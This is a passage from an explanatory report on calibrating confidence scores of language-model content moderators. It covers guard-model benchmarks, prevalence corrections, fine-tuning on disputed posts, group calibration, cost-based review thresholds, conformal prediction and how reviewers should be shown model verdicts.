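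| Raw confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 100 | 62 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 58 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 85 | 0.85 |

Accuracy falls from the first row to the second, which breaks the condition, so the method merges them into one step at 120/200 = 0.60. This doesn't change the verdicts, because the method is applied here to confidence in the chosen label. But it can create ties. The first 200 cases now share a score, so the team can no longer use it to decide which of them to check first.

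This flexibility requires more labelled posts, because each step needs its own. With 100 posts in a step, the typical sampling error of its accuracy is up to 0.05. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) compared corrections on 11 collections of census, credit and similar records. Isotonic regression gave the best overall calibration and cut the original error by about two thirds, but it reduced the scores' ability to separate the two classes by about 1% on average. The comparison used simple classifiers of tabular data, so the size of the gain may not carry over to language models.

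| Method | Data it needs | Can it change verdicts? | Can it change the order of cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Labelled posts | No | No |
| Contextual calibration | A blank input | Yes | Yes |
| Batch calibration | Unlabelled posts from the stream | Yes | Yes |
| Isotonic regression on confidence | Many labelled posts at every score level | No | Only by creating ties |

### Nine guard models on twelve benchmarks

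Liu's team tested the corrections on nine guard models, using twelve benchmarks. Seven benchmarks contain prompts to chatbots, four contain chatbots' replies, and one contains both prompts designed to get around safeguards and the replies to them. All nine models judged replies, but only six judged prompts.

Most predictions from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence between 90% and 100%, well above their accuracy. In an appendix to the study's first version, Liu and colleagues report that they did not find this pattern in the two versions of Aegis or in MD-Judge, a guard model from the Shanghai AI Lab. Even the lowest average calibration errors were above 0.10, at 0.144 for WildGuard on prompts and 0.114 for MD-Judge on replies.

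The corrections helped far less than in Hu's tests. These are average calibration errors, calculated from the published results:

| Correction | Prompts, all seven sets | Prompts, five mixed sets | Replies, four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.211 | 0.188 | 0.213 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.205 | 0.179 | 0.198 |
| Contextual calibration | 0.215 | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Batch calibration | 0.257 | 0.197 | 0.214 |

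Liu and colleagues conclude that contextual calibration works best for prompts, because it lowered the average error of five of the six models. WildGuard's error rose so much that it raises the average in the table. But two of the seven sets contain only harmful prompts, and on those any correction that pushes verdicts towards "unsafe" looks like an improvement. Contextual calibration cut WildGuard's error on these two sets from 0.044 to 0.002 and from 0.063 to 0.001, but raised it from 0.338 to 0.587 on OpenAI's moderation set, where about 31% of prompts are harmful. On the five sets that mix harmful and harmless prompts, it helped only two of the six models.

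Contextual calibration did even worse on replies, and another of the team's experiments suggests why. Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" a probability of 98.8% when both the prompt and the reply were blank, but 16.4% when the prompt was harmful and only the reply was blank. A baseline measured with both blank is therefore a poor estimate of the model's bias when there is a real prompt. A moderator that reads a post together with its thread could have the same problem.

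The weak results for temperature scaling probably come from the data used to fit it. Liu's team fitted each temperature on the 450 prompts of XSTest and applied it everywhere else. The average error fell from 0.156 to 0.111 on XSTest but stayed at about 0.20 on the other four mixed sets of prompts. The team also capped the temperature at 5, lower than the best value for five of Hu's six models, though guard models may not need such high temperatures. Hu fitted and tested on the same mixture of benchmarks, which is the easiest case. Liu's team reports in its conference slides that fitting on data from the same domain gives better calibration. A platform should therefore fit the temperature on its own posts rather than rely on a published one.

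The six models' average error was 0.51 on prompts designed to get round safeguards. Contextual calibration lowered it to 0.44, and temperature scaling only to 0.49. No method in the study made confidence scores on these prompts trustworthy.

### When harmful posts are rare

Even a well-fitted score goes wrong if harmful posts are rarer on the platform than in the test set. Suppose a score is the probability that a post is harmful, calibrated on a set in which half the posts are. If harmful and harmless posts otherwise look the same on the platform as in the test, the correction is

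new odds = old odds × (odds of harm on the platform / odds of harm in the test set)

A score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. In the test set the odds of harm were 1 to 1, and on a platform where 1% of posts are harmful they are 1 to 99. The corrected odds are 9 × 1/99 = 0.091, which is a probability of 0.091 / 1.091, or about 0.08. A score of 0.99 becomes 0.50.

The same thing happens to flags. Gemma-2-9B had a false alarm rate of about 27% and a miss rate of 7.5% in Hu's test. Here is what those rates produce among 10,000 posts:

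| | Half of posts harmful | 1% of posts harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts flagged | 4,625 | 92.5 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 1,350 | 2,673 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 77% | 3% |

The model distinguishes harmful posts from harmless ones as well as before, but there are now 99 harmless posts for every harmful one. Its false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for half of its flags to be correct at the same miss rate. The model is now right more often when it judges a post harmless, with about 99.9% of those judgements correct.

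The 3% figure is probably too pessimistic for a real platform. Many of Hu's harmless items come from benchmarks designed to provoke false alarms, and ordinary posts about birthdays and football should be easier to judge. The direction of the effect is still clear.

A temperature fitted on a balanced set can't adjust for the rarity of harmful posts, because it moves all scores towards 0.5 or all away from it. When harm is rare, confidence should be lower in flags and higher in clearances. A team can fit the temperature on a sample rich in harmful posts and then apply the odds formula, using an estimate of prevalence from a random sample. This estimate will be rough. At a prevalence of 1%, a random sample of a thousand posts would contain only about ten harmful ones, and the typical sampling error would be 0.3 percentage points.

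Prevalence also affects the choice of model. Hu scores models by (1 − π) × false alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate, where π is prevalence, λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, and lower scores are better. OLMo-2-7B has the best score of the six models when harm is rare, because it raises few false alarms. But at a prevalence of 1%, with misses and false alarms weighted equally, it scores about 0.10, while a system that never flags anything scores 0.01. At that prevalence, none of the models beats flagging nothing until a miss is treated as about 20 times worse than a false alarm. A platform where harm is rare therefore shouldn't use these models' default verdicts, which flag a post whenever "harmful" is the more likely label.

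### Training on disputed posts

Retraining can change the verdicts themselves. Hu also tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had learned to reason from another model's output. The share of harmless items it flagged fell from 85% to 17%, and its calibration error fell from 0.368 to 0.109, but its miss rate rose from 8% to 21%.

Lu and colleagues tried training on posts that people disagree about. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 1,800 tweets from each level of agreement in the collection described earlier, using the majority's "yes" or "no" as the right answer. Squared error again measures the difference between the model's verdicts and the annotator share.

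| Training tweets | Accuracy, all test tweets | Squared error, all | Accuracy, 3–2 splits | Squared error, 3–2 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 0.186 | 54.1% | 0.229 |
| Unanimous | 75.8% | 0.167 | 58.2% | 0.237 |
| 4–1 splits | 77.0% | 0.155 | 59.7% | 0.229 |
| 3–2 splits | 74.0% | 0.135 | 56.3% | 0.167 |
| 4–1 and 3–2 splits | 82.5% | 0.108 | 61.8% | 0.198 |
| All three levels | 84.2% | 0.111 | 64.4% | 0.215 |

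Training only on the most disputed tweets brought the model closest to the annotator shares on such tweets, but left it about 10 points less accurate overall than training on all three levels. Some of that drop in accuracy comes from having a third as many training examples. The mixtures of two levels give the fairest comparison because they all had 3,600 tweets. The mixture without unanimous tweets reached 82.5%, compared with 79.3% and 80.3% for the two that included them.

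The advantage of training on disputed tweets did not appear in a second model, Qwen2.5-7B. Its accuracy was about 82% after training on any two of the three agreement levels, and training on three-to-two splits alone reduced its squared error on such tweets only slightly, from 0.238 to 0.224. For both models, training on all three levels gave the best accuracy but only a small improvement in squared error on the most disputed tweets. Fine-tuning made the models better at predicting the majority, but they remained nearly as rigid as before when the majority was slim.

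The gains also hardly transferred to a separate collection of implicit hate speech. Llama's accuracy there was 58.9% before fine-tuning and between 59.1% and 59.4% after training on any single level, so a platform would need disputed examples from its own posts to train on.

Putting examples in the prompt takes fewer resources than fine-tuning but has mixed effects on confidence. The best mixture of examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 80.1% to 83.9%, but every mixture made its squared error on three-to-two splits slightly worse. For Qwen2.5-72B, both measures improved.

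### Reinforcement learning that penalises confident errors

Reinforcement learning on right and wrong answers tends to make models more accurate without lowering their confidence. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, investigated why in three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They replaced the model's reasoning on one case with reasoning from another case that led to the opposite verdict. The verdict flipped 92% to 100% of the time, and token confidence stayed close to 1. The final word apparently just repeats the conclusion of the reasoning, so its probability carries little information about whether that conclusion is right.

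Ordinary reinforcement learning can't fix overconfidence by rewarding the less confident answers, because there are hardly any. When the researchers sampled 64 answers per item on moderation data, token confidence was above 0.99 in at least 94% of them.

They therefore added a separate training target for the verdict word. If the verdict is right, the target probability is 1. If it is wrong, training pushes the probability towards an even split between the options, which lowers confidence without reversing the verdict. The researchers trained the models on 500 prompts from OpenAI's moderation set, then tested them on the rest of that set and on XSTest, which they had not used in training. The table shows averages across the three models.

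| Training | Accuracy, OpenAI set | Calibration error | Accuracy, XSTest | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 0.193 | 79.8% | 0.189 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 86.5% | 0.042 | 83.0% | 0.090 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 88.5% | 0.113 | 84.6% | 0.153 |
| Calibration-aware version | 88.9% | 0.076 | 85.4% | 0.103 |

The new method kept the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning and removed about a third of its calibration error. But on a separate test of common sense, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell by 2.7 points.

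The training target may explain some of the remaining overconfidence. If a model is right on a share *a* of similar posts, the average target for its verdict word is *a* × 1 + (1 − *a*) × 0.5, or (1 + *a*)/2. At 60% accuracy, that is 0.80. At the 89% accuracy the models reached on the OpenAI set, it is about 0.945, so a model that matched its target exactly would still have confidence about 0.055 above its accuracy.

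Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to give the recorded label directly, has no such built-in excess because its best probability is *a* itself. It gave the lowest calibration error on both moderation sets, though it lowered accuracy by about 2.4 points, and it needs no lengthy reasoning for each post. It looks like the better first choice for a team with a few hundred labelled posts and an open model. The main comparison leaves out temperature scaling, which would take even less computation.

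### Training towards annotator shares

Neither experiment gave the model the annotator share as its target. Doing so takes only a small change to the usual penalty. If a share *s* of people call a post offensive and the model gives "offensive" a probability of *q*, the penalty is

−[*s* ln *q* + (1 − *s*) ln(1 − *q*)]

Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predicted probability *q* equals *s*, the share of people who call the post offensive. For a post that three of five people call offensive, a prediction of 0.60 gives a loss of 0.67 and a prediction of 0.99 gives a loss of 1.85. If the target is the majority label instead, the losses are 0.51 and 0.01, so training favours confident predictions even when a large minority disagrees. Training on each person's vote as a separate example has the same effect as training on the share.

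The evidence for this approach is stronger for small classifiers, such as the one Ni and colleagues tested, than for large language models. In principle, the majority verdict need not become less accurate, since it is still the label with a probability above 0.5. The main drawback is the extra labelling required, because a share based on only five people is imprecise. The resulting score also cannot be used as the probability that a post breaks a rule.

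### Calibrated overall, wrong for one group

A score can be right on average because it is too low for one group and too high for another. Suppose a model gives 1,000 posts a probability of harm of 0.80:

| Dialect | Posts | Actually harmful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority dialect | 900 | 760 | 84% |
| Minority dialect | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

The score is perfectly calibrated overall, but for the minority dialect it is twice what it should be. A single temperature can't fix this, because it gives all 1,000 posts the same new score. The example is based on the bias against dialects described earlier. *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on moderation that changes over time, notes that overall measures can hide such failures in subgroups.

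Groups can differ in ways that are hard to see from the text. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Perspective API's scores matched annotators' judgements of reclaimed slurs best for the slur against women. For the other two slurs, annotators tended to see less hate when they imagined that the author belonged to the group. The same words would then need different scores depending on the author, which a correction based only on the slur could not provide. Similarly, Hu's temperatures were fitted on English items, so they can't be assumed to work for posts in Hindi or Arabic.

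The stricter standard, multicalibration, requires scores to match outcomes within every group and at every score level. Tax and colleagues built a correction for this at Meta. It gives small decision trees the original score and features such as country or age, and the trees learn where the score is too high or too low. Correcting scores in one part of the data can make them less accurate in another, so the process repeats until the error on held-out data stops falling. Users of the method must choose the features but don't need to list the groups in advance.

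On the 11 public collections, this method reduced the worst group's error by 56% on average, compared with about 10% for isotonic regression. In live tests at Meta, it beat Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models. It reduced calibration error for 86% of another 120 production models, but increased it by at least 7.6% for a tenth of them. The researchers traced most of a sample of the failures to mistakes in setting up the data, such as training and testing on different populations. The public collections ranged from 11,000 to 3.2 million records, far more than most teams have in labelled posts, and none tests language models as moderators.

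The first obstacle to correcting scores by group is getting enough labelled posts. If each group needs about 100 posts at each score level, a team with ten groups and five levels must label about 5,000. Fitting one temperature per group takes fewer labels, but it can't correct scores that are too high when the model flags a post and too low when it clears one. Prevalence may also differ between groups, in which case the team needs a separate estimate for each group.

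Correction by group also requires accurate labels for each group. If annotators mistake a dialect for abuse, the correction will calibrate the scores to that mistake. The platform also has to know which group a post belongs to. It can usually detect the language and often the group being discussed. But an author's ethnicity or sexuality is sensitive information, which the platform may have no right to collect, and a guess from the text may be wrong.

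Correcting scores separately for each group can give different scores to two posts that had the same raw score, which can change verdicts and how cases are ranked. These changes are intended, but they don't guarantee fewer mistakes. If 40% of the posts in the minority dialect were harmful, a model that gave every one of them a score of 0.40 would be calibrated for that dialect but unable to tell its harmful posts from its harmless ones.

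## Deciding which cases people should review

A platform can use a well-calibrated score to choose between removing a post, leaving it up and sending it to a reviewer. The best choice depends on how likely the post is to break the rule and how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

### A rule derived from costs

Suppose that removing a harmless post costs 10, leaving a harmful post up costs 40, and a review costs 1. Only the ratios between these numbers matter. If *p* is the probability that the post is harmful, and reviewers are always right, the expected costs are:

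- remove: 10(1 − *p*)
- leave up: 40*p*
- review: 1

Removing a post has a lower expected loss than reviewing it when 10(1 − *p*) < 1, or *p* > 0.90. Leaving it up has a lower expected loss than reviewing it when 40*p* < 1, or *p* < 0.025. Reviewers get the posts between those two thresholds.

These thresholds apply to the probability of harm, which is easy to confuse with confidence in the verdict. If a model clears a post with 0.95 confidence, *p* is 0.05, so the post still goes to a reviewer.

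Without reviewers, the platform should remove posts above *p* = 0.20, where keeping and removing a post each have an expected loss of 8. A review therefore saves the most at 0.20, where it replaces that loss of 8, compared with a loss of 5 at 0.50.

### When reviewers make mistakes

If reviewers wrongly remove a tenth of the harmless posts they see and wrongly clear a tenth of the harmful ones, a review costs 1 + 0.1 × 10(1 − *p*) + 0.1 × 40*p*, which simplifies to 2 + 3*p*. The table gives the cost for other error rates.

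| Reviewers' error rate | Leave up below | Remove above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.025 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.054 | 0.62 |
| 30% | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| 44% or more | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The more often reviewers make mistakes, the more cases the platform should decide automatically, and at an error rate of 44% no review is worth its cost. If reviewers are wrong 10% of the time, the platform automatically removes posts that have up to a 38% chance of being harmless. A platform that finds this unacceptable has probably given too little weight to wrongful removals, or should spend more on each review, for example by showing reviewers the thread.

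The calculation also assumes that reviewers are equally reliable on every post. They are probably less reliable on the posts sent to them, because those tend to be hard cases, and moderators often disagree about hard cases.

### When the score is overconfident

Overconfidence pushes scores towards 0 and 1, so it moves posts out of the review range at both ends. The effect can be large. Hu fitted a temperature of 6.2 for Gemma-2-9B, which turns a raw score of 0.90 into 0.59 and one of 0.025 into 0.36.

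If a platform applied the thresholds to the raw scores, about 41% of the posts it removed at a score of 0.90 would be harmless. Each removal at that score would have an expected cost of 4.1, compared with 1 for a review. About 36% of the posts it left up at 0.025 would be harmful, at an expected cost of 14 each. Overconfidence therefore causes wrongful removals at high scores and missed harm at low scores, and no reviewer sees either kind of error. These percentages assume that half of all posts are harmful, as in Hu's test, so a platform would first have to correct them for its own share of harmful posts.

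Recent commercial models also need this check. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) tested models on 14 social-science concepts and advises against using their raw confidence as a cut-off. Yadav compared the toxicity probabilities that 14 recent models stated for 56 news comments. Calibration error ranged from 0.05 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.19 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model's figure is rough because the sample was so small, but a platform that changes models should expect to set its thresholds again.

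### When there are too few reviewers

A fixed cost per review is a simplification, because every post in a queue delays the ones behind it. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, account for this delay in their model of a moderation system. A simple approximation is to raise the assumed cost of a review until the queue is short enough. If reviewers are always right, a cost of 3 narrows the review range to between 0.075 and 0.70.

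The posts that most need review are those where even the better automatic action has a high expected loss. Yadav's data show how this differs from choosing the most uncertain posts. Yadav set the loss from a missed harm at 5, a wrongful removal at 1 and a review at 0.5, so without review the platform should remove posts whose probability of harm is above 0.167. The table gives the average loss for the classifier System One over all possible review budgets, where lower is better.

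| How the platform chooses posts for review | Average cost |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.546 |
| Calibrated probability closest to 0.5 | 0.554 |
| Raw score closest to 0.5 | 0.504 |
| Highest expected cost of the better automatic action | 0.505 |
| With perfect knowledge of the costs | 0.417 |

Choosing posts for review by their calibrated uncertainty was slightly worse than choosing at random. Choosing by raw score did well only by luck, because a raw score of 0.5 corresponded to a calibrated probability of 0.24, which is near 0.167. That advantage could disappear with a better calibrated model or different costs, so choosing by expected cost is safer.

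Neither method is designed to find the posts that people dispute. To find them, Yadav asked the classifier six narrower questions, such as whether a comment was a threat or an insult, and measured how undecided the answers were on average. This picked out the most disputed quarter of comments with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.46 for the classifier's own uncertainty. It did little better than chance on a separate hate-speech collection (0.52), and it hardly reduced costs. A platform that wants people to decide contested questions of value should therefore reserve some review time for disputed posts and select them separately.

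### Different harms, different thresholds

The seriousness of a mistake varies with the type of harm, so the thresholds should too. The weights given to mistakes below are invented, and a review again has a weight of 1.

| Suspected violation | Wrongful removal | Missed harm | Leave up below | Remove above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult to a politician | 20 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Threat of violence | 10 | 400 | 0.0025 | 0.90 |

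Removing political criticism by mistake damages public debate, while one more insult does a politician little harm. A platform can therefore leave up a post about a politician that has a 20% chance of breaking its rule on insults. A missed threat can lead to an injury or a death, so even a 1% chance that a post is a threat justifies a review. Reporting the author to the police needs its own threshold, because a false report harms the author far more than deleting a post does.

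Very low thresholds are difficult to verify. To confirm that fewer than one in 400 posts left up is a real threat, a team would have to label several thousand of them. For threats, it may be safer to add a rule that sends certain posts, such as those that name a person and a place, to a reviewer whatever their score.

Signs of suicide risk don't fit this table, because removal may harm the person the platform is trying to protect. If the author is in danger, deleting the post can cut them off from friends who would have replied. The expected harm from removal rises with the probability of risk, so no score is high enough to justify removal on these grounds. Posts that encourage others to kill themselves need a separate rule, under which removal makes sense.

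### Remove, warn or offer help

Without review, an action is worth taking when *p* is above *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the cost of acting needlessly and *b* is the cost avoided by acting when it is needed. For example:

| Action | Cost if needless (*a*) | Cost avoided if needed (*b*) | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer help to the author | 1 | 50 | 0.02 |
| Put a warning on the post | 1 | 25 | 0.04 |
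| Remove the post | 10 | 40 | 0.20 |

With a single threshold for help, warnings and removal, a platform would offer help too rarely or remove posts too often. The actions also depend on different probabilities. Offering help depends on whether the author is at risk, a warning on whether the post would distress readers, and removal on whether it breaks a rule. A post about surviving a suicide attempt could score high on the first two and near zero on the third, so the model should be asked about each separately.

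Warnings can also cover posts that people don't review. If a review counts as a loss of 3 and a warning reduces the loss from a harmful post from 40 to 15, the plan with the lowest expected loss is to leave a post up when its probability of being harmful is below 0.04, add a warning from 0.04 to 0.14, send it to a reviewer from 0.14 to 0.70, and remove it above 0.70.

The low threshold for offering help is justified only if needless offers do little harm, which depends on their wording. The message "You seem to be suicidal" asserts a state of mind that the post may not support, and it will hurt or annoy many of the people who receive it by mistake. "Support is available if you need it" offers help without making a claim about the author.

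### How well models judge self-harm and threats

Most research on suicide risk tests models' ratings of severity and provides little evidence about confidence scores. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of studies of older chatbots, found that the chatbots matched clinical standards adequately at the extremes of risk but failed at intermediate levels. In one of the studies, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini rated suicide risk in military veterans. The models rated the most acute cases lower than mental health professionals did, and the least acute cases higher. GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran.

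Errors of this kind are especially damaging to a threshold rule. If a model scores the most acute cases too low, they can fall below the threshold for review. If it scores mild cases too high, they fill the queue. Reviewers may not correct all of these errors, since the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study disagreed most about suicide and self-harm.

*Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* is more positive about detection, reporting that models can detect signs of suicide risk, partner violence and substance misuse, but that their judgements of severity still need careful calibration. Partner violence is quite different from a threat posted against a stranger, so platforms have little published evidence for setting a threshold for threats and will need their own labelled examples.

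How a model responds to signs of risk matters as well as the risk score it assigns. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, 2025) found that the open model OLMo-2-32B became less likely to invite further conversation as users gave more signs of risk. Judd warns that this may leave people feeling dismissed and discourage them from seeking help. An automatic rule that hides or deletes posts above a certain risk score could have the same effect.

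### A second model that predicts errors

Bachar and colleagues built the most complete system for deciding when to send a language model's verdicts to people. It works in four steps:

1. The moderation model answers "yes", "no", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". The third answer means that context is missing or unclear, and the fourth that the policy doesn't settle the case.
2. The system collects the probabilities of the possible answers, the model's stated confidence, and whether it chose either inconclusive answer. If it did, the system asks again and allows only "yes" or "no".
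3. A second, much simpler model uses these signals to estimate the probability that the verdict is right. It learns from cases with known answers.
4. The system accepts the verdict if this estimate is above a threshold, and otherwise sends the case to a person. The researchers chose the threshold that minimised cost on a separate set of cases, usually around 0.5.

The two inconclusive answers also indicate who should handle a case. Bachar and colleagues propose sending cases with missing evidence to senior reviewers and using policy gaps to revise the guidelines. Models chose these answers in fewer than 5% of cases, but ignoring them raised costs, most clearly for two Gemini models.

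On English texts from OpenAI's moderation dataset, the second model ranked errors better than token probabilities alone for all seven moderation models tested. The AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.93 for GPT-4o mini but barely changed from 0.90 for GPT-4o. The second model sent 148 of GPT-4o mini's verdicts to people, and the published totals imply that about 95 of them were wrong. The best simple rule, based on the gap between the two most probable answers, caught about 103 errors but sent 331 verdicts to people, more than twice as many.

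Results on short videos were mixed. The AUROC rose for GPT-4o mini but fell from 0.75 to 0.68 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. For two of the nine models, using the system cost more than accepting every verdict, even by the researchers' own calculation of costs.

The reported savings are much less convincing than the error detection. Bachar and colleagues give a cost of $38 for GPT-4o mini with the second model, compared with $132 for the best simple rule and $127 for accepting every verdict. But their formula adds the cost of each missed error and subtracts the cost of each caught one, which counts the same saving twice. The figures imply about $0.60 per review and $0.94 per undetected error, so the 148 reviews alone cost about $89. Adding the roughly 40 missed errors brings the total to about $127, the same as accepting every verdict. With the same correction, the other six models cost between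 $133 and $170, more than they would with no review.

This follows from the assumed costs. If a review costs 64% as much as an error, it is worthwhile only when the verdict has more than a 64% chance of being wrong, and reversing a yes-or-no verdict would then cost less than reviewing it. The error predictor becomes valuable when errors cost much more than reviews. If an error cost ten times as much as a review, GPT-4o mini's results would imply a total cost equal to that of about 550 reviews with the second model, 650 with the simple rule and 1,350 with no review.

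The estimated cost of an error is low because the researchers counted only the business lost when dissatisfied customers leave, not the harm to people whose posts disappear or who receive threats. Seven of the nine authors list an affiliation with Zefr, a moderation vendor, and the prompt likewise told the model to act as a "meticulous Chief Marketing Officer". A social platform could reuse the method, but it should set its own costs.

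The main results come from moderation models answering directly, because step-by-step reasoning had inflated their confidence. The second model may need new labelled data when the content changes. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested similar error predictors for security filters on unfamiliar datasets, and found that the predictors' scores could rank errors usefully even when calibration got worse.

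### What review bought in Safety-Flag

Hu measured how much the error rate on automated cases falls when a platform sends people the verdicts with the lowest token confidence. The last column, calculated from Hu's results, shows how many of the cases sent to people were errors.

| Model | Error rate, no review | After a fifth go to people | After half go to people | Errors among the half sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
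| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% | 23% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% | 33% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% | 39% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% | 60% |

Gemma's selective risk, the error rate on the cases left to the machine, fell by half. OLMo's fell by less than a quarter, and if people checked half of its verdicts, one in four of the rest would still be wrong. OLMo's confidence is a poor guide to which of its verdicts are wrong. Reviewers would find more errors in OLMo's verdicts than in Gemma's, but only because OLMo makes more errors overall.

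The benefit of each review also shrinks as more cases go to people. Qwen2.5-32B was wrong in about 39% of the least confident fifth of its verdicts, but in only about 12% of the next three tenths. If an error costs ten times as much as a review, that second group is barely worth checking.

This test set the uncertain cases aside without having anyone review them. If reviewers misjudged 10% of those cases, the overall error rate for Gemma and the reviewers would be about 9%, the average of 8.4% on the automated half and 10% on the reviewed half. Few platforms could review half of their posts, so the column for reviewing one fifth is more realistic, though still optimistic.

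### Conformal prediction

The cost rule needs calibrated probabilities. Conformal prediction is a way of setting a threshold that controls the error rate even when the scores are badly calibrated. For a target of 90%, it works like this:

1. Take 99 labelled posts that the model did not train on.
2. For each post, subtract the probability the model gave to the right label from 1. A high result means that the model found the right label surprising.
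3. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.70.
4. For each new post, keep every label with a probability of at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.

If a new post scores 0.80 for "harmful" and 0.20 for "harmless", only "harmful" remains and the platform can act on it. If it scores 0.55 and 0.45, both labels remain and the post goes to a reviewer. With a very accurate model, the cut-off can rise above 0.5, so that some posts keep neither label. Those posts should also go to a reviewer.

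If the new post comes from the same stream as the 99 labelled ones, the right label will be among those kept at least 90% of the time on average. This is because the new post's result is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible positions among the others, so it has a 90% chance of being in one of the first 90. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. But if the model is often confidently wrong, the 90th result will be close to 1, almost any label will pass, and more posts will go to reviewers.

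This guarantee limits errors across all posts, but the error rate can be higher among those labelled automatically. A post that keeps both labels always counts as a success, so all the errors fall on the others. If 30% of posts keep both labels and the right label is missing from 10% of all posts, the error rate on the automated 70% is about 14%. The "right" label is also only the one recorded in the labelled posts, so if that was a majority vote, the guarantee concerns agreement with the majority. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) instead uses conformal prediction to compare moderation models with individual annotators.

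In *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024), Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz applied the method to news comments that at least ten people had rated. They used DistilBERT, a small classifier much weaker than current language models. The method met its 90% target almost exactly, and comments that kept both labels went to a moderator. The classifier had mislabelled about 41% of those comments, so nearly three in five reviews were of comments it had labelled correctly. The researchers also trained the classifier to predict how much raters would disagree, and let moderators choose how much predicted disagreement should trigger a review.

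A platform that is most concerned about missed harm can set a limit on its miss rate. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies this approach to filters that block attacks on AI systems, using models such as GPT-5.4 mini. The method searches for a prompt that lets through as many harmless requests as possible while keeping the miss rate below the chosen limit. The limit holds with a stated probability, such as 95%, because the sample of labelled cases may be unrepresentative by chance.

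### Where the guarantee fails

An average of 90% can hide poor results for a small group, just as good overall calibration can. If the method keeps the right label for 837 of 900 posts in a majority dialect and 63 of 100 in a minority dialect, it meets the 90% target overall, but the rates are 93% and 63%. An average can also hide failures on rare harms. If 2% of posts are harmful, a system that labels every post harmless is right 98% of the time but misses all the harmful ones.

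The usual remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group or label. When Villate-Castillo and colleagues did this for toxic and non-toxic comments, the share of reviews that found an error fell from about 41% to 35%. Separate thresholds get complicated when groups overlap, as when a post is in a minority dialect and also concerns religion. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) presents a method for overlapping groups, including those to which a post only probably belongs, and tests it on toxic comments among other data. The method is more accurate when each group has more labelled posts, but halving the error takes about four times as many. No method can give a useful guarantee for every individual post.

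The guarantee also fails when content changes, although the platform needs it most for unfamiliar posts. The argument about the 100 positions assumes that new posts resemble the labelled ones, and a new slur or a sudden conflict breaks that assumption. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) describes an extreme case where a system reaches 90% by covering everything familiar but fails systematically on what it has not seen.

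### What a reviewer should see

All these rules rely on the reviewer judging the post independently. A fluent explanation from the model can undermine that by giving the reviewer one reading before they have considered others. Someone who first reads "the author is hostile to immigrants moving into the street" will probably find it harder to see that "they" could be gulls or developers. The reviewer may then approve a motive that the model invented, and the record will show that a person checked it.

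Influence of this kind can make review worse than automatic removal. Suppose the model flags posts for removal that each have a 60% chance of being harmful. With the original costs, removing a post automatically has an expected cost of 4. If reviewers uphold every correct flag but are also persuaded to uphold 80% of the mistaken ones, review has an expected cost of 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 × 10 = 4.2, which is higher because reviewers prevent only a fifth of the wrongful removals.

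Hiding the model's reasons altogether has a cost too. A model may know that a phrase is coded abuse, or that a word has a harmless meaning in another country, when the reviewer does not. The order in which the reviewer gets the information offers a reasonable compromise:

1. Show the post, its thread and the relevant rule, without the model's verdict or score.
2. Ask for a provisional verdict, with "not enough context" and "the rule does not settle this" among the options.
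3. Show the model's verdict with the exact words it relies on, and at least one rival reading. Put factual claims, such as the meaning of a slang term, apart from claims about the author's motive.
4. Let the reviewer change the verdict, and record both versions.

This takes longer than approving a ready-made explanation, so a platform might use it only where a mistake would be serious. For simpler cases, a short note such as "inconclusive evidence: who are 'they'?" points the reviewer to the problem without suggesting an answer.

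A platform can run a small trial to measure how much a model's explanations sway reviewers. It would give reviewers posts with known policy labels, including some that the model got wrong but explained persuasively. It would randomly assign reviewers to see the explanation before judging the post, after giving a provisional verdict, or not at all. If those who see it first uphold more of the model's mistakes than the others do, the explanation is swaying them. The platform can also use the results to estimate a realistic reviewer error rate for the cost rule.

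## Checking a system in use

Thresholds and corrected scores are based on posts that people have already labelled. To check whether they still work, a platform has to keep sampling the posts its model is judging now, including those the model did not flag.

### Sampling flagged and unflagged posts

Flagged posts can reveal false alarms, but only unflagged posts can reveal missed harm, so an audit needs both:

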